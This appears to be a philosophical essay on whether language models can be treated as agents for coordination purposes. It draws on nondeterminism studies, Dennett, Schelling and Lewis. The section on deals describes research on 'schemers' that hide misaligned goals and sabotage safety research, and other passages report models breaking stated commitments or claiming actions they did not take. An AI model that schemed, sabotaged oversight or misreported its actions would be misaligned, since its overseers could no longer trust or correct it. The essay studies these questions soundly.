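# Are language models agents? Inconsistent behaviour, irrelevant features and the difficulty of coordinating with AI systems

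## What is meant by a language model, an agent and coordination

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Developers train it further to follow instructions, and many connect it to software that lets it search, send messages or pay for things. People who give work to such a system have to anticipate what it will do. They mostly anticipate what other people will do by considering what those people want and believe. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether this method also works for language models, and much of the disagreement depends on how consistently the models behave.

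Anticipation matters because of coordination: choosing one's own action in the light of what another party will probably do, where both do better if the choices fit together. A traveller who reserves a hotel room in Leeds because she expects an AI assistant to get her onto the Friday morning train is coordinating with the assistant. If it books Saturday, she pays for a room she cannot use. How sure she needs to be depends on what a mistake would cost her. (To speak of the assistant as "doing better" already presupposes that it has a goal, which is the point in dispute.)

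### From context to output

A model takes in and puts out tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Everything it has before it at a given moment is its context: the user's request, earlier turns of the conversation, any documents, and often instructions from the developer that the user never sees. From the context the network computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Token i receives

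p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the temperature, is an adjustable setting. A low temperature piles the probability onto the highest-scoring tokens and a high one spreads it out. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and starts again.

Two runs of the same request can therefore differ. If, after the words "The best train leaves at", the probability of "seven" is 0.7 and that of "nine" is 0.3, about three in ten runs will continue with "nine", and everything that follows in those runs will build on that word. Each run is a separate instance, and all instances share the same weights, the numbers the network acquired in training.

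Runs at temperature 0 can still differ, even though the software skips the draw and takes the highest-scoring token. In the 2025 Thinking Machines blog post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He gave a large open-weight Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All the runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City".

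He attributes the split to rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the sum. For example, 0.1 plus 10^20, minus 10^20, comes out as 0, while 0.1 plus (10^20 minus 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the server adds numbers. Other users' requests can therefore change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. When He substituted routines that keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts matched. These routines are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, they increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

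The difference between "Queens, New York" and "New York City" is harmless, since both are true, but some differences grow. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning and affect whether the answer is right.

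Any word in the context can affect the result because the network computes its scores from the whole context, including the greeting, the layout and the order of the items in a list. Training often teaches a network to give some of these features very little weight. But nothing in the procedure excludes a word in advance, so we have to test whether a particular word affects the result.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for tool use as a model plus a "harness", a program that builds the prompts, runs the tools and takes the model through a loop of reasoning, acting and observing until the task is complete. For example, the model in a booking assistant might output a search query. The harness runs the search and adds the timetable to the context, and the model then outputs a choice of train. Because each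 result becomes part of the context for the next step, a slightly different query early in the task can bring back a different timetable, after which two runs may have little in common.

### Agents and the three stances

Engineers use "agent" for this kind of tool-using system. van Duijn and colleagues define agents as things that perform actions, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt. A model with a harness is an agent by definition in this sense. In the stricter philosophical sense, an agent is a system whose behaviour we can predict well by ascribing to it goals and beliefs about how to reach them.

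That definition derives from the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance uses the thing's material make-up and the laws of nature, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Someone taking the design stance ignores the material and assumes that the thing will work as designed. For example, almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

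Taking the intentional stance means treating something as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. In Dennett's example, Mrs Gardner's husband phones to say that he will be home within the hour and is bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears her half of the call can predict that a car will soon pull up and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. A physicist could make the same prediction by tracking every particle, but this would take vastly more calculation.

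Not everything passes this test. Dennett rules out a lectern, even though it behaves just like a rational agent that wants to stay where it is, because we already knew that it would stand still and made up the desire to fit. The stance is useful where it gives us predictions that we could not practically get in any other way. These predictions need not be exact. In a typical chess position the rules permit a great many moves, and treating the opponent as someone who wants to win narrows them to perhaps half a dozen.

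The intentional stance also works imperfectly on people. When someone seems to hold contradictory beliefs, Dennett says, the stance gives no stable answer about what they believe, and he thinks there is then no fact of the matter. If agency consists in a pattern of behaviour that can be predicted from goals and beliefs, then inconsistent behaviour that breaks this pattern often enough counts against a language model being an agent.

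A contributor to *grokking the intentional stance*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out a weakness in this definition. The stance's success in the circumstances observed so far does not explain why it should keep working in new ones. If an assistant has handled a hundred ordinary bookings as the stance predicted, we still don't know whether the stance will predict how it handles its first booking during a rail strike.

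One can take any of the three stances to a language model. He's explanation of the 80 Feynman texts is a physical-stance explanation. A commenter on *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a design stance in which the training process takes the place of the human designer, much as evolution does for plants and animals. The essay argues that the intentional stance works best, largely because the best models' output is so hard to distinguish from a person's. This supports the intentional stance less than it seems to, because text can closely resemble a person's and still be hard to predict from any one set of goals.

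### What makes a feature irrelevant

Irrelevant features are parts of the input that should make no difference to the action, given the task and the goal one ascribes to the system. For example, a traveller might write to an assistant, "Book me the cheapest train that gets to Leeds before ten on Friday." The assistant's choice should depend on fares and arrival times, but not on whether she began with "hello", the order in which the timetable lists the trains, or whether the booking site writes the date as 9 October or 2026-10-09.

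Both conditions matter. If she had written "book the first train on the list", the order of the list would determine which train to book. If she mentions a heavy suitcase and asks for an easy trip, the number of changes becomes relevant. An observer who thinks the assistant is really trying to earn commission for the booking site will regard the commission on each ticket as highly relevant, though the traveller never mentioned it. Dennett also makes relevance part of belief ascription. On his account, we credit people with the truths that bear on their interests, not with everything in view. He does not normally know, for example, the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers in a room, although he could easily count.

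This still allows us to explain away apparently irrational behaviour by adding a desire. Suppose the assistant tends to book the first suitable train in the list, even when a cheaper one is listed lower down. We could still describe it as a rational agent by saying that it desires trains at the top of lists. Sometimes that description will be right, if it also predicts how the assistant picks hotels and restaurants. If it only restates what the assistant has already done, it is as uninformative as attributing desires to the lectern.

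### Four kinds of consistency

Consistency means behaving in the same way when nothing relevant has changed. The word covers several properties, and a system can have some of them without the others. The Leeds booking illustrates each one.

The traveller could send the same message to five fresh instances. If four buy a ticket for the 06.33 and one buys a more expensive ticket for the 07.03, the assistant is inconsistent across repeated runs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* by running each task five times, with the temperature at zero wherever the model allows it. The tasks include airline customer service. They assess the outcome separately from the steps that led to it, and find that models tend to take similar kinds of action from run to run but vary the order. Only the ticket matters to the traveller, but an auditor who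 has to check how the assistant spends a company's money will also care about the steps.

She could also reword the request as "I need to be in Leeds before ten on Friday, cheapest train please." If this changed the booking, the assistant would be inconsistent across wordings. Exact paraphrases are hard to write, though. "By ten" allows a train that arrives at exactly ten, while "before ten" does not, and "keep the cost down" is a softer demand than "cheapest", so an assistant that reacts to either change may be responding to a real difference in meaning. Rabanser and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, write five paraphrases of each task, so their results depend partly on whether those paraphrases preserved the meaning.

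An assistant can also be inconsistent across contexts, meaning that it makes a different booking when the request is the same but its surroundings change. For example, the site might list the trains in reverse order, or the traveller might have spent the previous ten minutes asking about something unrelated. Rabanser and colleagues test part of this by reordering data fields, changing date formats and renaming the parameters of tools. Their score is the success rate after the change divided by the success rate before it, capped at 1. This is a sensible way to measure lost performance, but it can miss inconsistency. If the new date format makes an assistant fail ten bookings that it used to get right and succeed at ten that it used to get wrong, the score is still 1.

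Finally, what the assistant says may not match what it does. After buying the ticket, it adds, "I'll watch the fare and rebook if it drops." In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) study promises like this, made by systems that cannot act after they finish replying. They gave 293 requests for later action, over half of them from handwritten templates, to four small open-weight models with no tools and no information about their own set-up. In 45.9% of the replies, the model promised something it could not do or claimed to have done something it had not. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was 4.4%, though that model also judged the replies, including its own. Briefly telling the small models about their set-up ("You run only when the user sends a message") cut their failures nearly in half, so some of the failures were due to missing information.

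Models also break promises that they could keep. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models expressed strong or absolute commitment to a rule in every run, then broke it under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. Because the models always expressed this commitment, asking them about it did not help predict which runs would break the rule.

The measured gap between what a model says and what it does depends heavily on how the stated decision is extracted. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compares the decision a model states with the action it then takes. The two disagreed 26.4% of the time for one model and 22.0% for another when software had to pick the decision out of free prose. Disagreement fell to 0.7% and 1.8% when the models had to put the decision in an explicit tag, so most of the apparent disagreement came from parsing errors.

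Some of it may still be real. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a decision into a belief about the situation, a preference over outcomes, and a mechanism that turns the two into an action. It describes three cases in which the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, navigating a small grid with walls, moved into a wall although it correctly reported in a separate query that the way was blocked. Three illustrative cases don't show how often this happens, but the division is useful. An assistant that books a train arriving at 10.15 may have misread the timetable, its training may have led it to put a low fare above punctuality, or it may have had both the belief and the preference right and still bought the wrong ticket. The intentional stance predicts actions from beliefs and desires, so it can accommodate a false belief or an odd preference.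 It is much less useful in the last case, where the action does not follow from the assistant's beliefs and desires.

### Consistent is not the same as correct

A system can be consistent without being accurate. An assistant that misreads "Friday" as "Saturday" every time is perfectly consistent, but it is no use to anyone who relies on it without knowing about the error. A traveller who has noticed the error can at least allow for it, which she cannot do if the assistant picks the wrong day only now and then. Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the system succeeds. The score is 1 if the system succeeds in every run or fails in every run, 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five, and 0 if it succeeds in half of them. A system that goes from always failing to succeeding half the time therefore becomes more accurate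 but less consistent.

The question is whether people can predict language models by ascribing goals and beliefs to them, and do so well enough to plan joint work, given how much the models' behaviour varies. One answer is that they can, because models are enough like things that have beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein support part of this answer in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, where they argue that models meet key conditions in several philosophical theories of representation. A second answer is that the goals belong to a character the model portrays, so a user deals with something like a figure in a story rather than with the network itself. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this answer in *The Persona Selection Model*. A third answer is that models are not agents in the ordinary sense but are closer to printing presses, which pass on what people have written. Lederman and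 Mahowald (2024) first defend and then challenge this position in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*.

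## Why coordination depends on predicting the other party

Whichever of these answers is right, the traveller with the hotel room in Leeds has the same practical problem. Her best choice depends on what the assistant chooses, and she has to commit before she sees its choice. People solve problems like this every day, often without talking, and how they do it shows what a user would need to know about a language model before relying on it.

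### How people arrive at the same choice

Suppose two people have to meet in New York City but cannot contact each other to agree on a place or time. One well-known answer, which the American Economic Association recounts, is to wait under the clock in Grand Central Station at noon. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) calls such an answer a focal point, meaning an option that stands out to both parties, so that each can expect the other to choose it. Schelling told the Richmond Fed in an interview that he designed the exercise to find out whether people could coordinate without any communication.

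People can often coordinate without communicating. Thomas Schelling gave people a map with one house and many crossroads and asked where they would go to meet a partner holding the same map. Eleven people chose the house and would all have met. Four chose crossroads, each a different one. When the map had many houses and one crossroads, most people went to the crossroads. People look for something that is the only one of its kind, even though a house is no better than a crossroads as a meeting place.

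These experiments were small and informal, and the success rates vary a lot. In one, two partners each claimed a share of $100, and neither got anything if their claims added up to more than $100. Of 40 people, 36 claimed exactly $50. Matching on heads or tails was harder. In that experiment, 16 of 22 people in one role and 15 of 22 in the other chose heads, so randomly paired answers would match about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses.

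In one of Schelling's puzzles, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 must together pay $25 in tax. Each writes down a share without consulting the other, and if the shares add up to less than $25, each has to pay the full amount. Income doesn't affect these rules, yet 12 of 16 people split the tax $10 to $15, in proportion to income. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most people switched to an equal split. So people's choices also shift with details that are irrelevant under the rules. They could still coordinate because the details shifted both parties' choices in the same direction.

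Good intentions alone do not ensure coordination, as Lewis explains in *Convention*. He defines a coordination problem as one where the parties' interests largely coincide and at least two combinations of choices are stable, meaning that each party would do worse by departing from the combination alone. For example, when a phone call drops, one person has to ring back while the other waits. Both want to resume the call and hardly care who rings, but they fail if both ring or both wait. Similarly, if two trains are equally cheap and a friend plans to join the traveller on one of them, an assistant that wants exactly what she wants could still book the other, because its goodwill does not determine which train it picks.

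Precedent helps because, if the original caller rang back last time, both people can expect the same again. But suppose you made yesterday's call and rang back when it dropped, and today the other person called you. Repeating what you did yesterday could mean that you ring back again, or that the original caller does. Lewis points out that any precedent can be extended in countless ways, and is useful only because people mostly notice the same analogies and ignore the rest. When enough precedents agree, they support a convention. *David Lewis On Convention*, which attacks Lewis's account, summarises it as the view that a convention is a regularity in behaviour that preferences and expectations sustain and that could have been otherwise. According to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), Lewis's account is arguably still the received view in philosophy.

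A user who learns from an assistant's past behaviour is also extending precedents to new cases. If the assistant has picked the quiet coach on ten train trips, she may conclude that it has learned her taste, when it may have just picked the first coach listed each time. She could count on another person to interpret the precedents in the way that seems natural to her, but she has much less reason to expect this of a network whose training she did not see.

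Where there is no precedent, people can put themselves in the other party's place. If I know what you believe and want, and that you are moderately rational, I can work through your reasoning to predict your likely action. This is Dennett's intentional stance applied to a partner. Predicting a partner is harder than predicting a bystander, because your reasoning depends on what you expect me to do, which depends on what you think I expect of you. Lewis doubts that people often have expectations beyond about the fourth level of this nesting.

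People also make themselves easier to predict by settling things in advance. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of partial plans, which organise a person's activity over time and with other people. In a separate article on the stability of intentions, Bratman describes humans as planners with limited resources and a strong need to coordinate, so it is rational for them to resist reopening a settled question. Much of this resistance is habit rather than deliberation. If the traveller has told her sister that she will arrive on Friday, her sister can arrange lunch without working out everything that might tempt the traveller to change her mind.

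A model's plan can persist from one conversation to the next only if it reaches the new instance as text in its context. *Convention for One Thought* argues that individual people often develop conventions with their own past and future selves, as when someone always leaves their keys in the same bowl. A note such as "the traveller has chosen the 06.33" could play the same role for an assistant, provided that later instances reliably treat the decisions in such notes as settled.

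### How much confidence reliance needs

A simple example shows how good a prediction has to be. Two parties each receive 10 if their choices match and nothing if they do not, and either can go alone for a certain 6. The traveller could, for instance, buy her own ticket, which is safe but costs her an hour. If p is the chance of a match, relying on the other party is worth 10p on average, so it beats going alone only if p is above 0.6. More generally, with M for the value of a match, L for a mismatch and A for going alone, reliance pays when

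p > (A − L) / (M − L)

If the hotel room is expensive and the traveller loses 20 from a mismatch, the threshold rises to 26/30, or about 0.87. In a harsher case from Lewis, relying on the other party gains 3 if it does its part and loses 26 if it does not, while the alternative gains 0 or 1, so reliance requires more than 90% confidence. The confidence needed also depends on which wrong action the other party is likely to take when it fails to do its part. In another of Lewis's examples, it ranges from 0.5 to about 0.95 depending on that action.

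In the 10, 0 and 6 game, one partner might do the expected thing 90% of the time and deviate at random, so relying on it is worth 9. Another might always do the expected thing when a certain feature is absent and always do the opposite when it is present, which is half the time. For example, the assistant might book Friday when the site writes dates in words and Saturday when it writes them in figures. The value of this second partner depends on what the user knows about the feature.

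| What the user knows about the second partner | What she does | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so she assumes that it always does the expected thing | Relies on it every time | 5 |
| That it does the expected thing half the time, but not when | Goes alone | 6 |
| The rule, but she cannot change her own choice to match | Relies on it when the feature is absent, otherwise goes alone | 8 |
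| The rule, and she can match either choice | Relies on it every time, and adjusts | 10 |

The assistant behaves identically in all four rows, so the harm comes from not knowing the rule. A user who knows it and can match either choice does better with this partner than with the one that is right 90% of the time. A partner that tossed a coin would also be worth 5 to someone who relied on it blindly, but studying it would not raise that to 10.

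In the last two rows, the user must also see the feature before she chooses. If the assistant's behaviour depends on a line in the developer's hidden instructions, knowing this doesn't help her, and she should go alone.

Her own experience can also mislead her. If she has used the assistant twenty times on a site that writes dates in words, she has seen twenty correct bookings and will reasonably put p close to 1. A partner who tossed a coin would produce such a run only about once in a million times. The assistant was certain to produce it on this site, and it is also certain to get the first booking wrong after the site changes its date format.

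### Random variation and hidden dependence

This difference determines whether repetition helps. Suppose an assistant answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are independent from run to run. The user can ask five times and take the majority answer, which is right whenever at least three of the five are right:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 0.94

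So the vote raises accuracy from 80% to about 94%.

Now suppose the assistant is still right on 80% of requests, but the other 20% contain a feature that flips its answer. Asking again repeats the feature, so all five answers are right on 80% of requests and all five are wrong on the rest. The majority answer is therefore right 80% of the time, the same as a single answer.

The agreement between the five answers makes this worse. With independent errors, all five agree only about 33% of the time, and when they do, they are almost certainly right. With the hidden dependence, they always agree, so their agreement is no evidence that they are right. A user who takes unanimity as a sign of reliability will be most confident in the system with the hidden dependence.

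Real systems probably combine the two. An assistant might be right 90% of the time on ordinary requests and 40% of the time on the fifth of requests that contain the feature, so that its overall accuracy is again 80%. Voting over five runs raises accuracy on ordinary requests to 99% but lowers it to 32% on the others, because a majority vote amplifies whichever answer is more common. Overall accuracy rises only to about 86%. How much averaging helps with an actual model depends on how its errors divide between the two kinds, which we can learn only by measuring them.

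If repeating a request doesn't help, varying it might. Suppose the user writes five versions, and each independently has a 20% chance of containing the troublesome feature. The errors are then independent again, and the majority vote is right 94% of the time. The answers will also sometimes disagree, which alerts her that the wording matters. But she has to know what to vary. Five paraphrases of the traveller's message would not reveal a dependence on the booking site's date format. This is a good reason to test repeated runs separately from changes of wording and format, as Rabanser and colleagues do.

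### People are inconsistent too

One might object that this argument would also apply to people, who forget, change their minds and respond to trivial details, yet manage to run railways together. Lewis's theory of coordination allows for such inconsistency. He takes decision theory to apply only approximately to ordinary people, whose preferences are imperfectly coherent, and his payoffs need only roughly indicate what someone prefers.

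The objection is right that inconsistency alone does not prevent coordination. But several things help people coordinate despite their inconsistency, and it is far from obvious that language models have the same help.

People share many of their biases. In the tax puzzle, the same incomes swayed both parties, so each could predict the other by consulting their own reaction. The experiment doesn't measure how often someone would answer differently if asked again, but coordination also depends on whether the partner's answer would change in the same way. Even people can't always predict each other by consulting their own reactions. Schelling remarks that anyone lost in a circular area might head for its centre, but only a person with mathematical training would expect to meet a partner at the centre of gravity of an irregular one. Models learn from human writing, so many of the same things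 may well be salient to them. They may also respond to things that no person would notice. Experiments in which models play coordination games with people can test how much the two overlap.

Even when people don't share a bias, they often know about it. Someone whose colleague is short-tempered before lunch can ask for favours in the afternoon. This is the case in the bottom row of the table, where knowing about a dependence prevents almost all the trouble it would cause if it were hidden. Users of a new model have had less time to learn its habits, and what they have learned may stop being true when the developer replaces the model.

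People also have reputations to protect. Schelling argues that many agreements hold only because each side values the future agreements it would lose by cheating. Two parties who don't yet trust each other can divide a large bargain into small ones. If each of two people will give a million dollars to the Red Cross only if the other does too, both may hesitate to go first. If they take turns giving small instalments, neither ever risks more than one instalment, and each sees the other keep the agreement.

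People can build trust by splitting a bargain into instalments, because each party knows that it will lose something by cheating. A user can similarly give an assistant small tasks before large ones. This is a reasonable way to estimate a random error rate, but it builds trust less well than instalments do between people. An instance whose conversation is about to end has no later bargain to lose, although the company that sells the assistant does. And if the large task contains a feature that none of the small ones had, good results on the small ones are little evidence of how the assistant will handle it.

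Some institutions make promises believable. A corporation's legal "right" to be sued, for example, allows it to make promises that others can believe. Schelling observes that a contractor with no assets to pay damages may be unable to make the same deal. An assistant has no assets, so any legal claim has to be against the company behind it. A refund for the wrong ticket would reduce the traveller's loss, so she would need less confidence in the assistant before relying on it, but it would not help her predict which ticket she would get. Other institutions make behaviour easier to predict. For example, a department store can put up a sign directing separated shoppers to meet at the information booth. A fixed request format that the developer has tested and published could do something similar for an assistant and its users.

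### Whether predictability is enough

Another objection accepts all of this but denies that it has anything to do with agency. A traveller can coordinate with a railway timetable without believing that the timetable has desires. The calculation behind the 0.6 threshold uses a probability and three payoffs, and the result is the same whether the probability comes from a theory of someone's goals or from a thousand recorded trials.

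This seems correct for a narrow, repetitive task. If an assistant books the right train in 99% of a large and varied set of trials, and tomorrow's request resembles those trials, the traveller can rely on it without knowing whether it has beliefs. She also doesn't need it to have an intention in Bratman's sense, because once the ticket is in the railway's database, that record keeps the plan fixed more firmly than most people's resolve would.

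Treating an assistant as an agent matters most in situations where no one has tested it. Suppose a strike cancels a traveller's 06.33 train. A timetable won't help her predict what happens next. If the assistant is well described as trying to get her to Leeds before ten at the lowest cost, she can work out that it will look for another train or perhaps a coach, even though she has never seen it handle a strike. The intentional stance is useful because it replaces a very long list of tested cases with a few goals and beliefs. This advantage shrinks when the assistant's behaviour has hidden dependences. If its search for an alternative also depends on how the cancellation notice is laid out, she has to test layouts as well, and each such discovery makes the assistant more like a machine whose responses have to be recorded one by one.

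A partner, unlike a timetable, also adjusts to the traveller. In the dropped phone call, both people are adjusting at once, so each needs some idea of what the other expects. An assistant that asks which night the traveller has reserved the hotel for, and books accordingly, does part of the coordinating, but she can benefit from this only if she can predict that it will ask.

Coordinating with a model requires predicting its behaviour accurately enough for what is at stake, whether or not the model is an agent. Treating it as an agent is one way to make those predictions, and takes little effort when it works.

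### Promises and deals

According to Lewis, two people who want to meet tomorrow need only state their present intentions. Each can even keep the right to change plans, since it is in both their interests to do what the other now expects. Stating intentions is not enough for a deal between parties whose interests differ. Schelling holds that a promise is needed whenever one party's final action is outside the other's control and the agreement leaves some incentive to cheat. The promise changes what the promiser has to lose. To make a deal, each side has to find out what the other wants, offer some of it, and have grounds for thinking that the other will still want it when the time comes to perform.

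Some AI safety researchers have proposed deals of this kind with future AI systems. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers deals with "schemers", systems that strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend while hiding the fact. An early schemer is too weak to have a good chance of seizing power and is likely to be replaced by more capable successors. Under the deal, it would, for example, reveal how it is misaligned or stop sabotaging safety research. In return, the developer would donate money to a foundation that represents the system's interests, since the system cannot own property or enforce a contract. Most of the money would stay in escrow until better tools could establish whether the system had kept its side of the deal.

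The proposal depends on the system having preferences that people can discover and can satisfy without giving up too much. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* suggests a behavioural test in which a model counts as wanting something if getting it would meaningfully change what the model does. In an experiment the article describes, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic gave the model Claude 3 Opus a way to object to tasks instead of deceiving them. In one version, they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. Claude accepted the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers made the donation. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering it the chance to take its objection to Fish directly.

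That is some evidence that offers can affect a model's behaviour, but much weaker evidence that this model wanted the money. Someone designing a deal needs to know which part of the offer made the difference, and whether the same would be true if the offer were reworded. If a model prefers a donation under one phrasing and free computing time under another, the developer does not know which to put in the contract.

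The model also has to predict the humans. Developers routinely place models in invented situations to see what they do, so a model has good reason to treat any offer as another test. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* proposes that a company reserve a special pair of tags and commit to never putting a deliberate falsehood between them, with narrow exceptions for pre-training data and some adversarial testing. Like the "right to be sued", this restricts the company so that the other party can believe it. Forethought presents the policy as a rough draft, and it would work only if models came to understand the tags and had reason to trust them.

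Even if a model sincerely agrees to a deal, it has to know about the deal in its other conversations. Redwood Research suggests putting a summary of the deal into later prompts or training the model on documents about it, and thinks training is probably the best option. It calls the matter unclear but is optimistic. It also lists reasons a model might accept a deal and be unable to keep it. In a different context, the model might fail to convince itself that it made the agreement. It might have agreed for no particular reason. Or it might be "fragmented", scheming in some contexts and merely looking for short-term ways to get a high training score in others. Redwood tentatively suggests paying only if the system really was scheming and really could help. This protects the developer's money, but it does not make a fragmented system stable enough for a longer deal.

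It isn't clear who the other party would be. Forethought says it might be the weights, a particular instance with its prompt, or a larger system made up of many instances, and that the concepts of wanting and of being an individual may not apply to AI at all. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, however, writes in Transformer that AIs need only act as though they can make deals. That seems right, and it fits the point that predictability is enough. But to act that way, an AI must also keep the deal later, in conversations that look nothing like the one in which it was made.

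Coordination is harder when more instances have to comply. Lewis imagines a millionaire who will divide his fortune among a thousand men if every one of them sends him $10, but will keep the money if even one does not. Lewis expects the scheme to fail and would keep his own $10. A promise on behalf of a whole model, such as a promise never to sabotage safety research, likewise holds only if every instance keeps it. If a thousand instances each keep it with a probability of 99.9%, and their failures are independent, the chance that all of them keep it is about 37%. If the failures share a hidden cause, every instance may keep the promise for months until some feature of the work changes and many break it at once.

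Smaller deals avoid much of this difficulty. Redwood Research says developers should be willing to pay a system immediately when it can show right away that the deal has improved its behaviour. If an instance points out a security flaw that engineers can check the same afternoon, the developer has received what it paid for, whatever the next instance does.

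## The view that language models can be treated as agents with beliefs and goals

Even a small, immediate deal assumes that the model wants something. People who hold the most favourable view of language models accept this, and think a model has beliefs and desires if these explain its behaviour better than the alternatives do. They do not claim that models are conscious or that anyone has located a desire inside the network.

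### Belief and desire as the best explanation

The theory behind this view is interpretationism, which holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Dennett is a prominent interpretationist. Lederman and Mahowald judge such a hypothesis by its accuracy, its power (whether it makes predictions in many circumstances that we can specify independently) and its tractability (whether the predictions are easy to derive). A hypothesis can be weak on one of these if it is strong on the others, and how good it has to be depends partly on which alternative explanations are available.

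For example, ascribing a desire to stay put to Dennett's lectern has no predictive power, because our only evidence for the desire is that the lectern stands still. Ascribing a desire for coffee to a woman is more useful, because it lets us predict that she will stop after several cups and probably want another tomorrow.

Interpretationists don't have to ascribe beliefs to everything that seems clever. Someone who chats for an hour with ELIZA, an early and very simple chatbot, might become convinced that it has beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald say this person would be wrong, because we can predict more of what ELIZA does, including its mistakes, by treating it as a lookup table than by ascribing beliefs to it.

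Modern models are harder to dismiss in this way. Suppose we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask what Lu is like. It might reply that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. A full explanation of that reply would involve the training data and billions of weights, and no one could use it to predict the next answer. We can predict much of the same behaviour just by saying that the model believes Lu is a French history professor. Older systems chose each word from counts of which words usually followed the previous few. People could often see why a particular word had come up, so ascribing beliefs to these systems was much less useful.

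Lederman and Mahowald also point to names that models invent. In one of their examples, a model calls Robespierre "Marion Starlight". On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for a particular thing. The theory covers this case unchanged if models have intentions. Otherwise, we need another account of how the name came to refer to Robespierre, or we have to deny that it does. Lederman and Mahowald take this as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. On many views, including theirs, rabbits, spiders and fish have these too, so it doesn't follow that models are conscious or highly intelligent.

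Goldstein and Levinstein follow the philosopher Robert Stalnaker in defining belief and desire in terms of each other. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. A single action therefore reveals very little about either. If an assistant books the 06.33 train, it may want a low fare and believe that this train is the cheapest, or it may want to arrive early and have no belief about fares. We can tell which by seeing what it books when the cheapest train is not the earliest.

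Some sceptics object that a language model only produces text and so hardly acts. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that some models now control robot arms, and that a person whose whole life took place in text could still have beliefs and desires. They cite an experiment by Mei and colleagues (2024) with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. An early version of ChatGPT offered more as proposer after it had played the responder. Goldstein and Levinstein read this as a sign that models can adapt to other players. But the earlier round was part of the text in the model's context, so the result doesn't show whether the model had learned what a responder would accept or merely carried over something from that text.

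Coding agents provide better evidence. They divide a request into subgoals, edit several files, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. We would expect a system with a goal to find another way to reach it when the first is blocked, and this behaviour is hard to explain as a fixed habit.

Goldstein and Levinstein nevertheless see three complications. The goals come from the user's prompt, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and several sources of behaviour (pre-training, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's) may conflict without any clear order of priority. The origin of the goals seems the least troubling for someone who only wants to predict the system. An employee's goals at work also come largely from an employer, and knowing the instructions makes her easier to predict. Conflict between the sources is worse, because the user can't tell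 from the request which of them will determine the system's behaviour.

### How much inconsistency the view can allow

Human behaviour has plenty of exceptions too. Beliefs and desires don't explain shivering, and they give the wrong predictions about slips of the tongue. Lederman and Mahowald argue that people still have beliefs, because enough of the relevant behaviour fits, and they apply the same standard to models. If a model invents the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, ascribing that false belief to it can still be useful, because the ascription predicts that the model will also say Lu's office is in Cambridge. If the model's other answers about Lu were radically inconsistent, the ascription would at some point stop explaining anything. If its answers to every question were this inconsistent, interpretationists would say that it has no beliefs.

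They set no percentage, and the theory gives no obvious way to find one. But we can still test whether a system has a particular belief or goal, because the standard is comparative. For example, "it wants the cheapest suitable train" has to predict bookings better than "it takes the first suitable train in the list", including on sites where the two hypotheses predict different bookings.

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is potentially the most serious threat to the view. If a slight change to a question can produce very different behaviour, it is hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by many means. They suggest two replies and say both need more work.

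One view is that each session creates a separate agent. An instance writing poetry and an instance playing chess have different goals, but within each session the goal explains the behaviour. This view fits the way people use models, and it removes the apparent conflict between the two goals. It also makes past behaviour less informative. If five instances receive the same booking request and one buys a more expensive ticket, the traveller may have dealt with five agents, one of which had a different goal. She could predict their behaviour only if the request reliably determined the goal, and the inconsistency between instances puts that in doubt.

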